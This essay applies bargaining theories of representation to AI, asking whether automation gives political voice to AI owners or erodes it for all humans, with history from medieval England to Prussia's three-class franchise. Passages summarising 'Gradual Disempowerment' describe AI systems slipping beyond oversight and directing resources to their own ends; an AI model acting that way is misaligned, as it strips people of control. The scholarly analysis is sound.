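# Would AI give political voice to its owners or take it from all humans? What bargaining theories of representation predict

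## Two predictions from one theory

Bargaining theories of representation, found mostly in political science and economic history, try to explain why rulers share power with some of the people they rule. According to these theories, a ruler gives people a say in government in exchange for something the ruler needs and cannot easily take by force, usually money or soldiers. Scholars based the theories on the history of European parliaments and have since applied them to oil states, tax policy in poor countries and the spread of democracy.

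More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up bargaining theories of representation. AI systems might come to do most of the work that governments tax and much of the fighting and policing that governments rely on. The people who do this work today would then have less to bargain with, but it is less clear who would gain. On one reading of the theories, political power moves to the people and firms that own the AI. The same theories also support an argument that humans in general, including the owners, lose influence.

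### How the bargain works

In the common form of the theory, a ruler needs a resource that other people hold and can withhold, so the ruler grants them political voice to secure it. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, calls this the bargaining model of representation and finds it in a wide range of scholarship, which she then criticises.

In fiscal-contract theories, the resource is tax revenue or credit. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that a government seeking revenue may do well to defer to the policy preferences of the citizens it wants to tax, because they will then pay more willingly. Citizens with more mobile assets may get better terms. In bellicist theories, the driving force is war. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, describes European rulers who had to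 extract men, arms, food and money from their own populations to fight their rivals. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative institutions. Tilly offered this as a sketch and warned that the essay contained few illustrations and no real evidence.

A medieval case has all three steps. By 1225 Louis VIII of France had taken Poitou from the English crown, and the young Henry III of England urgently needed money to hold Gascony. An assembly of his magnates agreed to a tax of one fifteenth of everyone's movable goods. The tax raised £40,000, according to History Today's *The Real Magna Carta*, and paid for an expedition that retook Gascony. In exchange Henry reissued Magna Carta, the charter of liberties his father had first conceded ten years earlier. In the preamble, translated in The National Archives' *Magna Carta, 1225*, Henry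 grants the liberties out of "spontaneous goodwill", but in the closing clause he records that the realm gave him the fifteenth in return for them.

How much a group can get from a ruler should depend on its leverage, which is what the ruler loses if the group withholds its resource, after allowing for what he can take by force or replace. Suppose a king wants 100 from his merchants. If they refuse, he can seize 70 and borrow another 10 abroad, so their leverage is the 20 he loses. It rises if the merchants learn to move their wealth out of his reach, and falls if he discovers a silver mine. Leverage doesn't depend on how much the merchants deserve a say, or even on how much they pay, so a group that pays a great deal but cannot refuse has none.

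Boucoyannis disputes that parliaments began this way. She argues that representation in medieval England started as a duty, because the crown was strong enough to order communities to send representatives and to tax the nobility, and that demands for rights came afterwards. By her count in *Medieval Institutions*, meetings about tax made up at most a third of the English and French total before 1350. This is a serious objection to the theory as an account of origins. It matters less for AI, because the question there is what happens to the voice people already have, and Boucoyannis allows that bargaining may be important once institutions exist, both for their survival and for their extension to new groups.

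### Formal rights and actual influence

Political voice is the ability to change what a government does. It can rest on a formal right, such as a vote, or on informal influence, such as lobbying, a strike or a threat to move a factory abroad. The political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady use a wider definition, reprinted by the Social Science Research Council, which covers any activity with "the intent or effect of influencing government action". By their definition, a petition that no official reads still counts. The narrower definition fits bargaining theories better, because in those theories a ruler has to give up some actual control over policy in exchange for cooperation.

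Formal rights and actual influence often differ. In 1297 Edward I of England wanted money for a campaign against France and was refused. He promised to take no more taxation "except with the common agreement of all the realm". The National Archives explain that he put the promise in a separate document because that would be easier to go back on than a new clause in Magna Carta. He later complained that the barons had forced it on him, and it was eventually revoked. Yet the influence behind the promise long outlasted the document, and by the early seventeenth century Parliament had legal control of taxation.

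The gap exists in modern democracies too. All American citizens can potentially vote, organise and contact officials, but Brady, Schlozman and Verba, in *Unequal Citizen Voice and the Broken Promise of American Democracy*, find that the affluent and well educated make themselves heard far more than others. In *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson distinguish the *de jure* power that political institutions allocate from the *de facto* power that tends to go with wealth. AI could therefore cause a large shift of influence without any parliament repealing anyone's right to vote.

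### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, used these ideas to make an argument about humanity's long-run fate. They describe a slow route to catastrophe, in which people and institutions hand over one function after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and no one, human or machine, needs to plan the outcome. Earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI had mostly imagined deliberate misuse or a fairly sudden seizure of control by AI systems.

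"Gradual Disempowerment" makes six claims. First, economies, states and other large social systems are currently fairly well aligned with what humans want, but this alignment isn't automatic. Second, they stay aligned because people act deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems rely on human labour and thought. Third, if the systems come to rely less on humans, both of these influences weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. Fourth, some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. Fifth, trouble in one system spreads to others. For instance, a company can turn money into favourable regulation, and the regulation into more money. Sixth, if several systems drifted far enough together, humans would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes,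 and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe.

"Aligned" usually describes an AI system that does what its developer or user wants. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, and their argument depends on distinguishing the two uses. Every AI system in a ministry could follow its instructions while the ministry served the public less and less.

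The second claim is the link to bargaining theory. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *implicit alignment* for the way an institution serves people partly because it cannot run without them. In their economic example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because their own work is useful to somebody. Pay for labour has taken about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output, so humans are on both sides of most transactions. The state similarly depends on taxpayers who mostly comply without force, officials who apply its laws, and soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Here they cite Tilly and the literature on rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil and tax their people little.

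Implicit alignment is a broader idea than bargaining, though. A government may build schools because its economy needs skilled workers, even if no worker has threatened to withhold anything. So the argument could still hold if bargaining theory fails in some cases. But it is harder to test because, as the paper points out, no one has ever seen a case without implicit alignment. Rentier states come closest, but even they need human soldiers and clerks.

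Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be comfortable, even richer than before, while their share of influence shrinks. Crime might be low and public services good. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI systems for advice on what laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is, until the main decisions have little to do with "citizens and even politicians". Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more productive than ever but marginal within the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or they live under a state that treats them as a nuisance to manage. Relative disempowerment is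 enough for people to lose their political voice, and this loss is harder to notice because living standards could be rising at the same time.

Governments could tax AI and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people dependent on the state. A population living on state payments no longer funds the state, so it loses its economic bargaining power and has to trust the state to keep paying, while the state gains leverage over it. Redistribution could still be worthwhile on this account, but it would not replace the lost bargaining power, and its survival would depend on whatever political voice people still had.

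The thesis remains contested; *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, is a critique of gradual scenarios as a class.

### Where the predictions part

Suppose AI does replace most workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation. But a data centre running AI is a revenue-bearing asset, meaning that it produces income a state can tax, and its owner still pays those taxes. If the three steps hold, that owner is in roughly the same position as Henry III's magnates in 1225. In the working-paper version of their article, Bates and Lien present their model as a way to see how particular parts of the private sector can gain control over public policy when a government needs revenue. Read literally, the theory seems to predict that one privileged group would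 replace another, and that the new group would probably be much smaller. This would be power concentration, in which a few humans gain most political and economic power at the expense of the rest.

Kulveit and colleagues note that the existing debate often centres on the possibility that AI gives power to its owners. They add the possibility that a great deal of power passes to the AI systems themselves, because the work is too fast, too large and too complex for anyone to oversee. An owner would then have little more than legal title.

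| | AI owners gain | Humans in general lose |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and taxpayers | Lose influence, because the state no longer lives on their earnings | Lose influence for the same reason |
| Soldiers and police | Lose influence, because machines supply the force | Lose influence for the same reason |
| AI owners | Gain influence, because the state depends on their assets | Lose influence, because they no longer steer what they own |
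| Who settles policy in the end | A small group of humans | No human group; AI systems and the institutions that run on them |

The two predictions agree about most of the population and disagree about the owners. They share several premises, which are easier to judge one at a time:

1. **Rulers reward those who pay.** People who supply tax revenue or credit get political voice in return. Both predictions use this, one to explain why owners would gain and both to explain why workers have influence to lose.
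2. **Rulers reward those who fight.** People who supply military force get political voice in return. This could be true where the premise about payment is false, or the reverse.
3. **AI moves both resources to AI owners.** Most taxable income comes to arise from AI instead of wages, and most usable force from coercive assets such as autonomous weapons instead of troops. An AI owner is a person or firm with legal title to AI systems, to the computers they run on, or to shares in the companies that hold them.
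4. **Owners can withhold these resources.** They can refuse, relocate or shut down, and the state cannot simply seize the asset or find another supplier. The prediction that owners gain depends on this. The prediction that humans in general lose does not.
5. **People whom rulers no longer need lose the voice they have.** Both predictions require this, and it goes beyond the three steps, which explain why a ruler grants voice and are silent on whether a later ruler can take it back.
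6. **Owners do, or do not, keep control of their AI.** If they do, and the other premises hold, power concentrates in their hands. If they do not, they lose influence with everybody else.

The third of these assumes that money and force come from the same source, but a government that buys autonomous weapons owns them itself. The state could then depend on private firms for tax revenue but on nobody outside itself for force, which would leave the firms in a weak bargaining position. The definition of an AI owner also covers both a pensioner with a few shares and a founder who controls the board, but only someone who can decide what a company does has anything to withhold.

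The premises also allow outcomes that match neither prediction. If the state can easily seize AI assets and its leaders keep control of them, owners gain nothing and power goes to whoever commands the state. If citizens keep their influence after their labour has lost its value, owners may become one strong lobby among several in what is still a democracy. The events of 1297, when a king made a promise under pressure and then escaped it, are a reason to worry about the fifth premise, though the later history of Parliament gives some reason to doubt it.

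## Political voice in exchange for tax revenue

Both predictions assume that rulers reward those who pay, and fiscal-contract theory makes the detailed case for that assumption. To be convincing, the theory has to explain why a ruler with soldiers would ask for money instead of taking it, and why taxpayers would believe what he promises in return.

### Why consent can yield more than force

Collecting by force wastes much of what it takes. The ruler has to pay the collectors, the owners know better than he does what they have and where it is, and next year they will hide more or produce less. In an invented example, a king sends soldiers to seize the wine in an importer's warehouse. After paying the soldiers and selling the wine in a hurry, he clears 40, while the importer, who has lost stock and customers, is 90 worse off. If the importer agrees to pay 60 instead, the king gains 20 and the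 importer saves 30. Both gain because the agreement preserves the 50 that the raid would have destroyed.

Margaret Levi (1988), in *Of Rule and Revenue*, assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get and asks what limits them. One limit is the cost of enforcement, which falls sharply under what she calls quasi-voluntary compliance, where people choose to pay but know the state will punish anyone it catches cheating. They keep paying as long as they trust the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and other taxpayers to pay. In Levi's comparison, English kings had a weaker bargaining position than French kings and conceded more to Parliament, but Parliament later made it easier for them to tax.

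The king's promise is hard to trust, because once the importer has restocked, the king can take the 60 and send the soldiers anyway. The importer knows this, so he keeps the warehouse half empty. A king who expects a long reign might keep his word to protect his reputation, but a king who is losing a war has more urgent concerns. His unlimited power therefore costs him money, because nobody should believe his promises. He can solve the problem by giving someone else the means to punish him if he breaks them.

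Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the English crown gave up power after 1688 and could raise far more money as a result. Merchants and bankers had reason to distrust the Stuart kings. In 1640 Charles I seized bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying his bankers. After the revolution, the crown could no longer tax without Parliament's consent, Parliament began to supervise spending, and judges came to depend less on royal favour. Parliament had also just replaced a king, so its threat to do it again was believable. North and Weingast's main evidence is that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on new loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

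*Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, 2006) finds that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved mainly with wars. *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (David Stasavage, 2003) argues that the credibility of the government's promise to repay depended heavily on which party controlled Parliament, since the Whigs had close ties to the government's creditors and the Tories did not. If Stasavage is right, an institution makes a ruler's promise credible only to the people with influence inside it, so a legislature could reliably protect AI owners while doing little for everyone else, or the reverse.

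### A formula for leverage

Let R be the revenue that a group provides when it cooperates, and let s be the share of R that the ruler could collect without its cooperation. Then:

**leverage = R(1 − s)**

For the wine importer, R is 60 and s is two thirds, so his leverage is 20, which is also what the king gains from the deal. The king should be willing to concede at most that much, and he may be able to concede less. If the king could replace some of the money by borrowing, s should include that share too.

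Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state raises 70 from taxes on wages and 10 from taxes on AI profits, and that it could collect 40% of either amount without the taxpayers' cooperation. Automation then reverses the amounts, so that taxes on wages raise 10 and taxes on AI profits raise 70.

| | Revenue before | Leverage before | Revenue after | Leverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage earners | 70 | 42 | 10 | 6 |
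| AI owners | 10 | 6 | 70 | 42 |

This is the simplest form of the prediction that owners gain. It relies on generous assumptions, and the value of s is probably the most important. In many countries employers deduct income tax before workers receive their pay, so workers can't easily stop paying it unless they stop working. If s for wages is really 0.9, wage earners have leverage of 7 before automation and 1 afterwards. Most of their current influence would then come from other sources, such as votes and strikes, and they would have less influence to lose through the tax system than the table suggests.

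For AI profits, s may be low. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that AI companies are multinationals whose most valuable assets are intangible, so they can transfer ownership to affiliates in low-tax countries. But governments can raise s by changing what they tax. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. The cloud company that runs the model would keep the records and check the count, much as an employer reports wages. If the check failed, the cloud company would apply a standard rate based on average use. If that failed too, the next step would be an audit with access to the model's inner workings. AI owners could pay more under this system and still have less leverage, because it would be harder to refuse. The system is weakest when a company runs its own models on its own computers. Irwin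 and colleagues would apply the same rules to such a company, but no independent party would keep the records.

The example also treats each group as if it acted together. Tens of millions of wage earners can't organise a tax strike without great effort, while a few large companies could coordinate easily, and one of them might be big enough to matter on its own. The example therefore understates the shift towards owners.

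### Wealth holders who want protection

Ben Ansell and David Samuels (2014), in *Inequality and Democratization*, argue that rich people want political voice so that the government will leave them alone. An autocratic state can tax or confiscate as it likes. People who are growing rich outside the ruling group have more to lose every year and no formal way to protect it, so they press for institutions that restrain the state.

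This contradicts a well-known account, developed by Carles Boix and by Acemoglu and Robinson, in which the struggle over democracy is mainly about whether the poor will get to redistribute the wealth of the rich. High inequality then tends to make elites resist democracy, since they would lose more under it. Ansell and Samuels think the effect depends on the kind of inequality. In their view, very unequal landholding is a sign of an entrenched elite that controls the state, and should hold democracy back. Very unequal income in an industrialising country usually means that new groups are getting richer, and should help democracy along. Their statistical comparisons of countries since the nineteenth century show this pattern. Income data for the nineteenth century are thin, though, and income inequality is only an indirect sign that a rising group exists and lacks representation. Britain before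 1832 is a clear example of a rising group without adequate representation, since Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, had no member of Parliament of its own.

AI owners fit half of this description. Their wealth is rising quickly, but in a democracy they are not excluded, since they can vote, donate and lobby. Ansell and Samuels's theory therefore implies that they have little reason to demand new formal rights, but good reason to defend their informal influence. The theory applies more naturally to an autocracy in which private firms build AI under a ruling party that they cannot remove. Even there the comparison is imperfect, because nineteenth-century manufacturers had the support of a large middle class and wanted general rules that also protected many other people, while a handful of AI companies might settle for private guarantees.

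### Rulers strong enough to tax the rich

People who want representation do not always get it. Boucoyannis explains in *Kings as Judges* (2021) how a crown strong enough to tax its nobles ended up with a strong parliament. English kings could also make their greatest lords attend Parliament and take part in its work as a court. Because the lords paid tax along with everyone else, they had a reason to ally with the knights and townsmen, and the assembly became strong. Where the crown could not tax the nobility, nobles kept their exemptions and had less reason to attend. In Castile, the nobles stopped attending the Cortes, the kingdom's representative assembly, after 1538.

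Levi and Boucoyannis disagree about whether the same kingdom's kings were weak or strong. Boucoyannis's account also poses a problem for the leverage formula, because a king who can compel payment has a high s, which should leave his subjects with little leverage and therefore little voice. The two accounts may be reconcilable, because the crown's strength also affects R. In an invented example, a strong king who gets 100 from his nobles and could collect 60 of it by force faces leverage of 40, while a weak king whose nobles pay him 5, all of it voluntarily, faces leverage of 5. The state has to be able to tax a group before that group's cooperation in paying is worth much. This doesn't fully answer Boucoyannis's objection about origins, but on both accounts untaxed elites don't get representation by paying.

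Lightly taxed AI owners would therefore not gain political voice through taxation. If automation makes AI enormously profitable but the state collects only 10 from it, owners' leverage stays at 6, as it was before automation. The formula implies that a company loses leverage each time it wins a tax cut, but that does not mean tax cuts make technology companies less influential in practice. The exempt nobles of continental Europe also had informal influence, and their exemption was itself a sign of it. If AI owners pay little tax and still get their way, their influence must come from something else.

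### Dependence on private investment

Apart from tax revenue, the most obvious source of owners' political influence is investment. Charles Lindblom (1977), in *Politics and Markets*, observed that in a market economy private firms decide what to build, where, and whom to hire. A government can forbid things but cannot order firms to invest, so it has to offer inducements. In *The Market as Prison* (1982) he added that firms don't need to threaten officials or meet with them to have this influence. If a new policy makes investment less attractive, firms invest less, jobs disappear and voters blame the government. Officials know this, so they avoid such policies. Because the government needs the investment itself, owners have influence whether or not they pay much tax.

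In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein (1988) tested the logic of this claim with a mathematical model and found it half right. Once a government taxes the profits that owners consume and exempts the profits they reinvest, it can achieve almost any division of consumption between workers and shareholders without reducing investment. But if owners expect such a tax before it arrives, they take their profits out while they can, and investment falls. A government therefore depends on owners most when it is trying to introduce a reform, and less once the reform has survived.

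American tax law has recently moved towards exempting reinvested profits, though without the heavy tax on what owners consume. Changes enacted in 2025 let companies deduct the full cost of many investments immediately instead of over several years. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that corporate tax payments fell 25%, or $96 billion, while profits rose, and attributes much of the drop to AI spending. Microsoft's current tax bill fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in a year. Other causes included the end of instalment payments on an earlier one-off tax and confusion over tariff refunds.

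The evidence is mixed on whether this shows a government deferring to AI owners because it needs their investment. Congress wrote the breaks for business in general, and businesses had wanted them since before the AI boom. Matt Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a liberal research group, told Faler that the companies would have built their data centres anyway. If he is right, the government paid for investment that nobody was going to withhold, which suggests either that lobbying succeeded or that officials overestimated the risk of losing it. Meanwhile, some Democratic senators want to curb the breaks for data centres, and a poll in July 2026 found more Americans opposed to data centres than in favour.

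Automation would also change Lindblom's mechanism, in which governments fear a fall in investment partly because people who lose their jobs can vote. If AI does most of the work, cancelling a data centre would eliminate few jobs, and the government would worry instead about growth, revenue, or falling behind a rival country. Replacing workers with AI could therefore reduce owners' leverage as well as workers'. But if citizens live on payments financed by AI, a fall in AI investment could threaten everyone's income.

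### Who pays now

The United States is the natural place to look for a shift in who pays taxes, since many of the largest AI companies are based there. The full-year figures below are from the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). The figures for the first ten months of the next fiscal year, October 2025 to July 2026, are from the US Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

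| Federal receipts | Fiscal 2025, $ billion | Share | Fiscal 2026, first ten months, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,656 | 51% | 2,369 | 53% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,748 | 33% | 1,523 | 34% |
| Corporate income taxes | 452 | 9% | 293 | 7% |
| Customs duties | 195 | 4% | 154 | 3% |
| Other | 183 | 3% | 147 | 3% |
| Total | 5,235 | 100% | 4,485 | 100% |

These categories don't match labour and capital exactly, because individuals also pay income tax on investments and business profits. In *The future of tax policy*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) attribute about a fifth of individual income tax to those sources and the rest to wages and retirement income. They conclude that labour supplies about three quarters of federal revenue. Applying their one-fifth estimate to the table gives a labour share of roughly 74% for fiscal 2025 and 76% for the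 ten months of fiscal 2026.

The AI boom has not yet shifted the source of federal revenue from workers to owners, and the corporate share has fallen. This also holds when comparing the same seven months of each year, which avoids seasonal effects. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that corporate receipts fell 23%, from $255 billion to $197 billion. Taxes withheld at source, mostly from pay, grew 3% to $2,228 billion, or 67% of all receipts. Income and payroll taxes that people pay by other means, net of refunds, grew 11%. Those include taxes on capital gains, so some of the money made from AI may be reaching the Treasury through shareholders' personal tax returns.

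According to *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts*, an ITEP report coauthored by Gardner, 706 large profitable corporations paid federal income tax equal to 10.4% of their US profits in 2025, when the official rate was 21%. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet each paid $13 billion to $19 billion less than they would have at the official rate. In *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?*, a reply to an earlier ITEP report, Michel objects that immediate deduction only changes when companies pay, since a cost deducted this year can't be deducted later. This is a good reason not to treat the 10.4% as permanent. But a company whose investment keeps growing gets new deductions each year, and can postpone much of the tax for as long as the growth lasts.

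The federal government also relies heavily on lenders. Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) reports spending of $7.40 trillion. The government therefore borrowed about 27% of what it spent, several times what corporations paid in tax. North and Weingast's argument applies at least as well to these creditors as to AI companies. If AI profits go largely untaxed while spending continues, bondholders may gain bargaining power faster than any other group.

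### From wages to consumption to capital

Present figures show little about an economy in which machines can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what a government should tax in such an economy. Today labour is the main source of tax revenue, and consumption and capital contribute less. In their first stage, labour matters little for production but humans still consume most of the output, so consumption becomes the main tax base. In the second stage, AI systems produce most output and use a growing share of it themselves, so the government has to tax capital directly.

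The decline of labour taxes follows from a limit on how much they can raise. Let α be the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε a measure of how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise. In the model that Korinek and Lockwood use, the most that a labour tax can collect, as a share of output, is:

**(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))**

If ε is 0.5, the limit is 50% of output when capital receives a third of income, under 10% when it receives 90%, and about 1% when it receives 99%. Korinek and Lockwood note that total output might grow so much that labour income rises in absolute terms. Workers' leverage, as the formula measures it, could then rise too. But a state with ten times its present revenue would be little affected by losing the tax revenue from workers, so the share is probably a better guide to political influence than the absolute amount.

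Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes to taxes on capital in the first stage because taxing the ordinary return on capital discourages saving. A steady consumption tax doesn't, since it takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later. It is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on the wealth people already have. A 25% tax added to prices is the same as a 20% tax on both: someone with 100 to spend gets goods worth 80 either way. In an economy with no wages, only the tax on existing wealth remains. They accordingly advise against taxing computing hardware or robots during this stage. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory position with the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

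They make an exception for economic rents, meaning profits above what an owner needs to make an investment worthwhile, such as monopoly profits. A government can tax these heavily without losing the investment. This also limits the influence that Lindblom described, because an owner who would build the data centre despite the tax cannot credibly threaten to stay away. In practice, rents are hard to distinguish from a fair reward for risk, and owners have a strong incentive to obscure the difference.

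Consumption taxes fail in the second stage because so much output never reaches a human consumer. The owners may already have everything they want and reinvest the rest, or AI systems may run companies themselves and direct resources to their own ends. Korinek and Lockwood model this with a single AI entity that owns all capital. The government takes a fixed fraction of that capital each year, and people live on the proceeds. Taking more lets people consume more now but slows the capital's growth, which leaves less to take later. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year. Under somewhat different assumptions, it is about 11%.

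This account describes what a government should do if it wants to maximise human welfare, but doesn't explain why it would want to, which is the main concern of bargaining theories. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Irwin and colleagues worry that a state that relies on AI taxes would neglect its citizens, and they want governments to pass token taxes before that happens.

### Who counts as a taxpayer

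During the consumption stage, everyone who buys anything pays tax, but this doesn't seem to give everyone fiscal leverage. A person with no wages or capital might receive 100 a year from the state. With a 25% consumption tax, her 100 buys goods worth 80 and covers 20 in tax. If she refuses to spend, the state loses 20 but can stop sending her 100, so she has no leverage. The state needs another source for the remaining 80, because it can't support itself by taxing its own payments. In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, that money comes from people who consume out of their own capital, and perhaps from capital that the government owns.

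AI owners thus become the main net taxpayers once wages are unimportant, even before the government taxes AI capital directly. But they can reduce what they pay by consuming less and reinvesting more. An owner who reinvests nearly everything resembles Boucoyannis's tax-exempt nobles and has little fiscal leverage. If most owners did this, the government would run short of money and have to tax capital. Owners would gain the strong bargaining position the theory describes only once they were making large payments under that tax.

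The people who bear the cost of a tax may also differ from those who send it to the government. Irwin and colleagues propose that AI companies pay token taxes, and they list as an open question how much of the cost customers would bear. Even if customers bore all of it, the company would be the one able to delay or misreport the payment, so it could have some leverage over revenue that its customers funded.

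In the second stage, whether there is anyone to bargain with depends on who controls the capital. If a few very rich people control it and no longer want to consume more, the prediction that owners gain still applies, because they are human taxpayers with a great deal to withhold. If AI systems run the companies and choose what to do with the surplus, the legal owner may have no real power to withhold anything, even though tax receipts could be the same as in the first case.

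John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem of definition in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought that only people who paid taxes should elect the assembly that imposed them. Nearly every working family already paid indirect taxes on goods such as tea and sugar, but Mill doubted that they felt the cost, so he suggested a small direct tax on every adult. He would also have denied the vote to anyone living on poor relief. By his standard, most people in a post-labour economy would lose the vote, however much consumption tax they paid. Modern democracies have generally rejected that standard and let citizens vote regardless of what they contribute, so a person living entirely on state payments would still have a vote, even without fiscal leverage.

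## Electoral systems that gave more votes to those who paid more tax

Several European states once gave the largest taxpayers the most votes, which came close to Mill's principle. Prussia, the biggest German state, did so from 1849 to 1918, and Sweden had a similar rule for local elections from 1862 until the end of the First World War. Both countries industrialised in this period, so new people became the main taxpayers while the rule stayed roughly the same. These cases are among the closest precedents for what could happen to political voice if taxable income moves from wages to AI.

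### The Prussian three-class franchise

Most adult men in Prussia could vote for the lower house of parliament, but their votes had very different weights. Officials ranked the voters in each district by the direct tax they paid. The top taxpayers who together paid a third of the district's total formed the first class, those who paid the next third formed the second, and everyone else formed the third. Each class chose the same number of electors, who then chose the members of parliament. Voting was public, and the first class voted last, so the richest men could see how everyone else voted.

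In 1861, one ward in the Pomeranian county of Belgard had 164 voters, who together paid 1,501 thalers in tax. The richest man paid 364 and the next richest 237. Their combined payment was more than a third of the total, about 500 thalers, so they alone made up the first class.

| Class | Voters | Tax paid, thalers | Average per voter | Weight of one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 601 | 300.5 | 80 |
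| Second | 2 | 402 | 201 | 80 |
| Third | 160 | 498 | 3.1 | 1 |

A first-class voter paid about 97 times as much tax as the average third-class voter and had 80 times the voting weight, so the system came fairly close to one vote per thaler. It could be much less proportional for individuals. One man in the third class paid 102 thalers and had the same voting weight as neighbours who paid two or three, while a man who paid 189 had 80 times that weight. In one Rhineland ward, three men each paid 270 thalers, but two shared the first class while the other shared the second with ten smaller taxpayers.

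In Prussia as a whole in 1913, the first class contained 4.4% of voters and the third 79.8%. The Social Democrats won 10 of the 443 seats with 28.4% of the vote, while the German Conservative Party won 149 seats with 14.8%. The class system caused only part of this gap between votes and seats, because constituency boundaries had barely changed since 1860 and favoured the rural east.

Sometimes a single man made up the first class, as in 2,214 of 29,028 wards in 1908. The most famous example is the steel manufacturer Krupp. The economists Sascha Becker and Erik Hornung write in a VoxEU article that he was the only first-class voter in his ward, while popular accounts say he was the only one in Essen. As the only one in his ward, he would have chosen one or two electors in a parliamentary election, in an assembly that usually had several hundred.

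Local government also used the three classes, and a single taxpayer could matter far more there. In Horst-Emscher, now part of Gelsenkirchen, the only first-class voter was a company, the Nordstern coal mine, which dominated the local council, according to frauenruhrgeschichte's *Für die Geschichte Gelsenkirchens ist ein neues Blatt aufgeschlagen*. Bavarian towns had no three-class system, but a company could vote there if it was one of the three largest taxpayers. It had to vote through an agent, who was supposed to follow its instructions, but some agents voted for a different party, as Niehuss (1989) reports in *Strategien zur Machterhaltung bürgerlicher Eliten*.

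### Votes and influence as industry grew

The Prussian government imposed the three-class system after the revolution of 1848 rather than agreeing to it in exchange for taxes. The German essay *Das Wahlproblem* attributes this decision to a wish to prevent another parliament as democratic as that year's. People already in power had chosen a rule they expected to suit them, so the Prussian case can show that voice sometimes follows tax, but not that a ruler who needs money has to grant voice.

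The rule had consequences its designers had not foreseen. Industry was small in 1849, and large landowners paid enough tax to fill the upper classes in much of the country. As industrialists grew richer, they paid more tax and so gained votes without having to negotiate for them. In industrial districts, they pushed some of the old elite into lower classes.

Becker and Hornung tested whether this affected policy, using 329 votes between 1867 and 1903 in which the lower house recorded each member's choice. Members whose constituencies had a few very large taxpayers were more likely to take the liberal side, usually the one industrialists preferred. For example, they tended to oppose nationalising the railways and to support a canal that landowners feared would bring in cheap foreign grain. The pattern was strongest where there were many large firms. Members were more conservative where land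 was very unequally owned.

The pattern remained after Becker and Hornung allowed for differences in industrial employment, urbanisation, literacy and religion, which suggests that it did not arise simply because industrial districts would have elected liberals under any system. The concentration of votes also did not predict how members voted on church questions, where industrialists had no particular common interest. Becker and Hornung estimated that a moderately greater concentration would have changed the outcome of two of the five important votes they examined closely.

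But influence in parliament mattered only to the extent that parliament could influence the government. In 1862 the lower house, which had a liberal majority, refused to fund a reorganisation of the army. Bismarck, the new prime minister, collected taxes and spent the money without an approved budget for four years. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, the house approved what he had done. Prussia's largest taxpayers had most of the votes and their representatives had refused consent, but the government still collected the revenue, so s in the leverage formula was close to 1. AI owners could be in the same position if they had excellent access to the legislature but no practical way to withhold tax.

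### Landowners who taxed industrialists

The political scientists Isabela Mares and Didac Queralt argue that the income tax often reversed the order that fiscal-contract theory describes, because people who already had political voice decided that other people should pay it.

In *The Non-Democratic Origins of Income Taxation*, Mares and Queralt (2015) found that the western countries that adopted the income tax early were those where few people could vote and a few families owned much of the land. This is evidence against a common explanation of the tax, that poor people won the vote and used it to tax the rich. In *Income tax is not the result of democratisation*, they explain that an income tax put a heavier burden on industrialists, so landed elites could use it against their rivals.

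In *Fiscal innovation in nondemocratic regimes*, Mares and Queralt (2020) test their argument on Prussia, which adopted a modern income tax in 1891. In the parliamentary vote, members from districts with more unequal landholding were more likely to support the tax. Mares and Queralt present this competition between elites as a third explanation for modern taxation, alongside war and class conflict, but it is unlikely to be a complete one. In *The Taxman Tools Up* (2009), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen find that extending the vote did make an income tax more likely, though only where a fairly large share of the population could already vote. Rivalry between elites may explain the early adopters better than the later ones.

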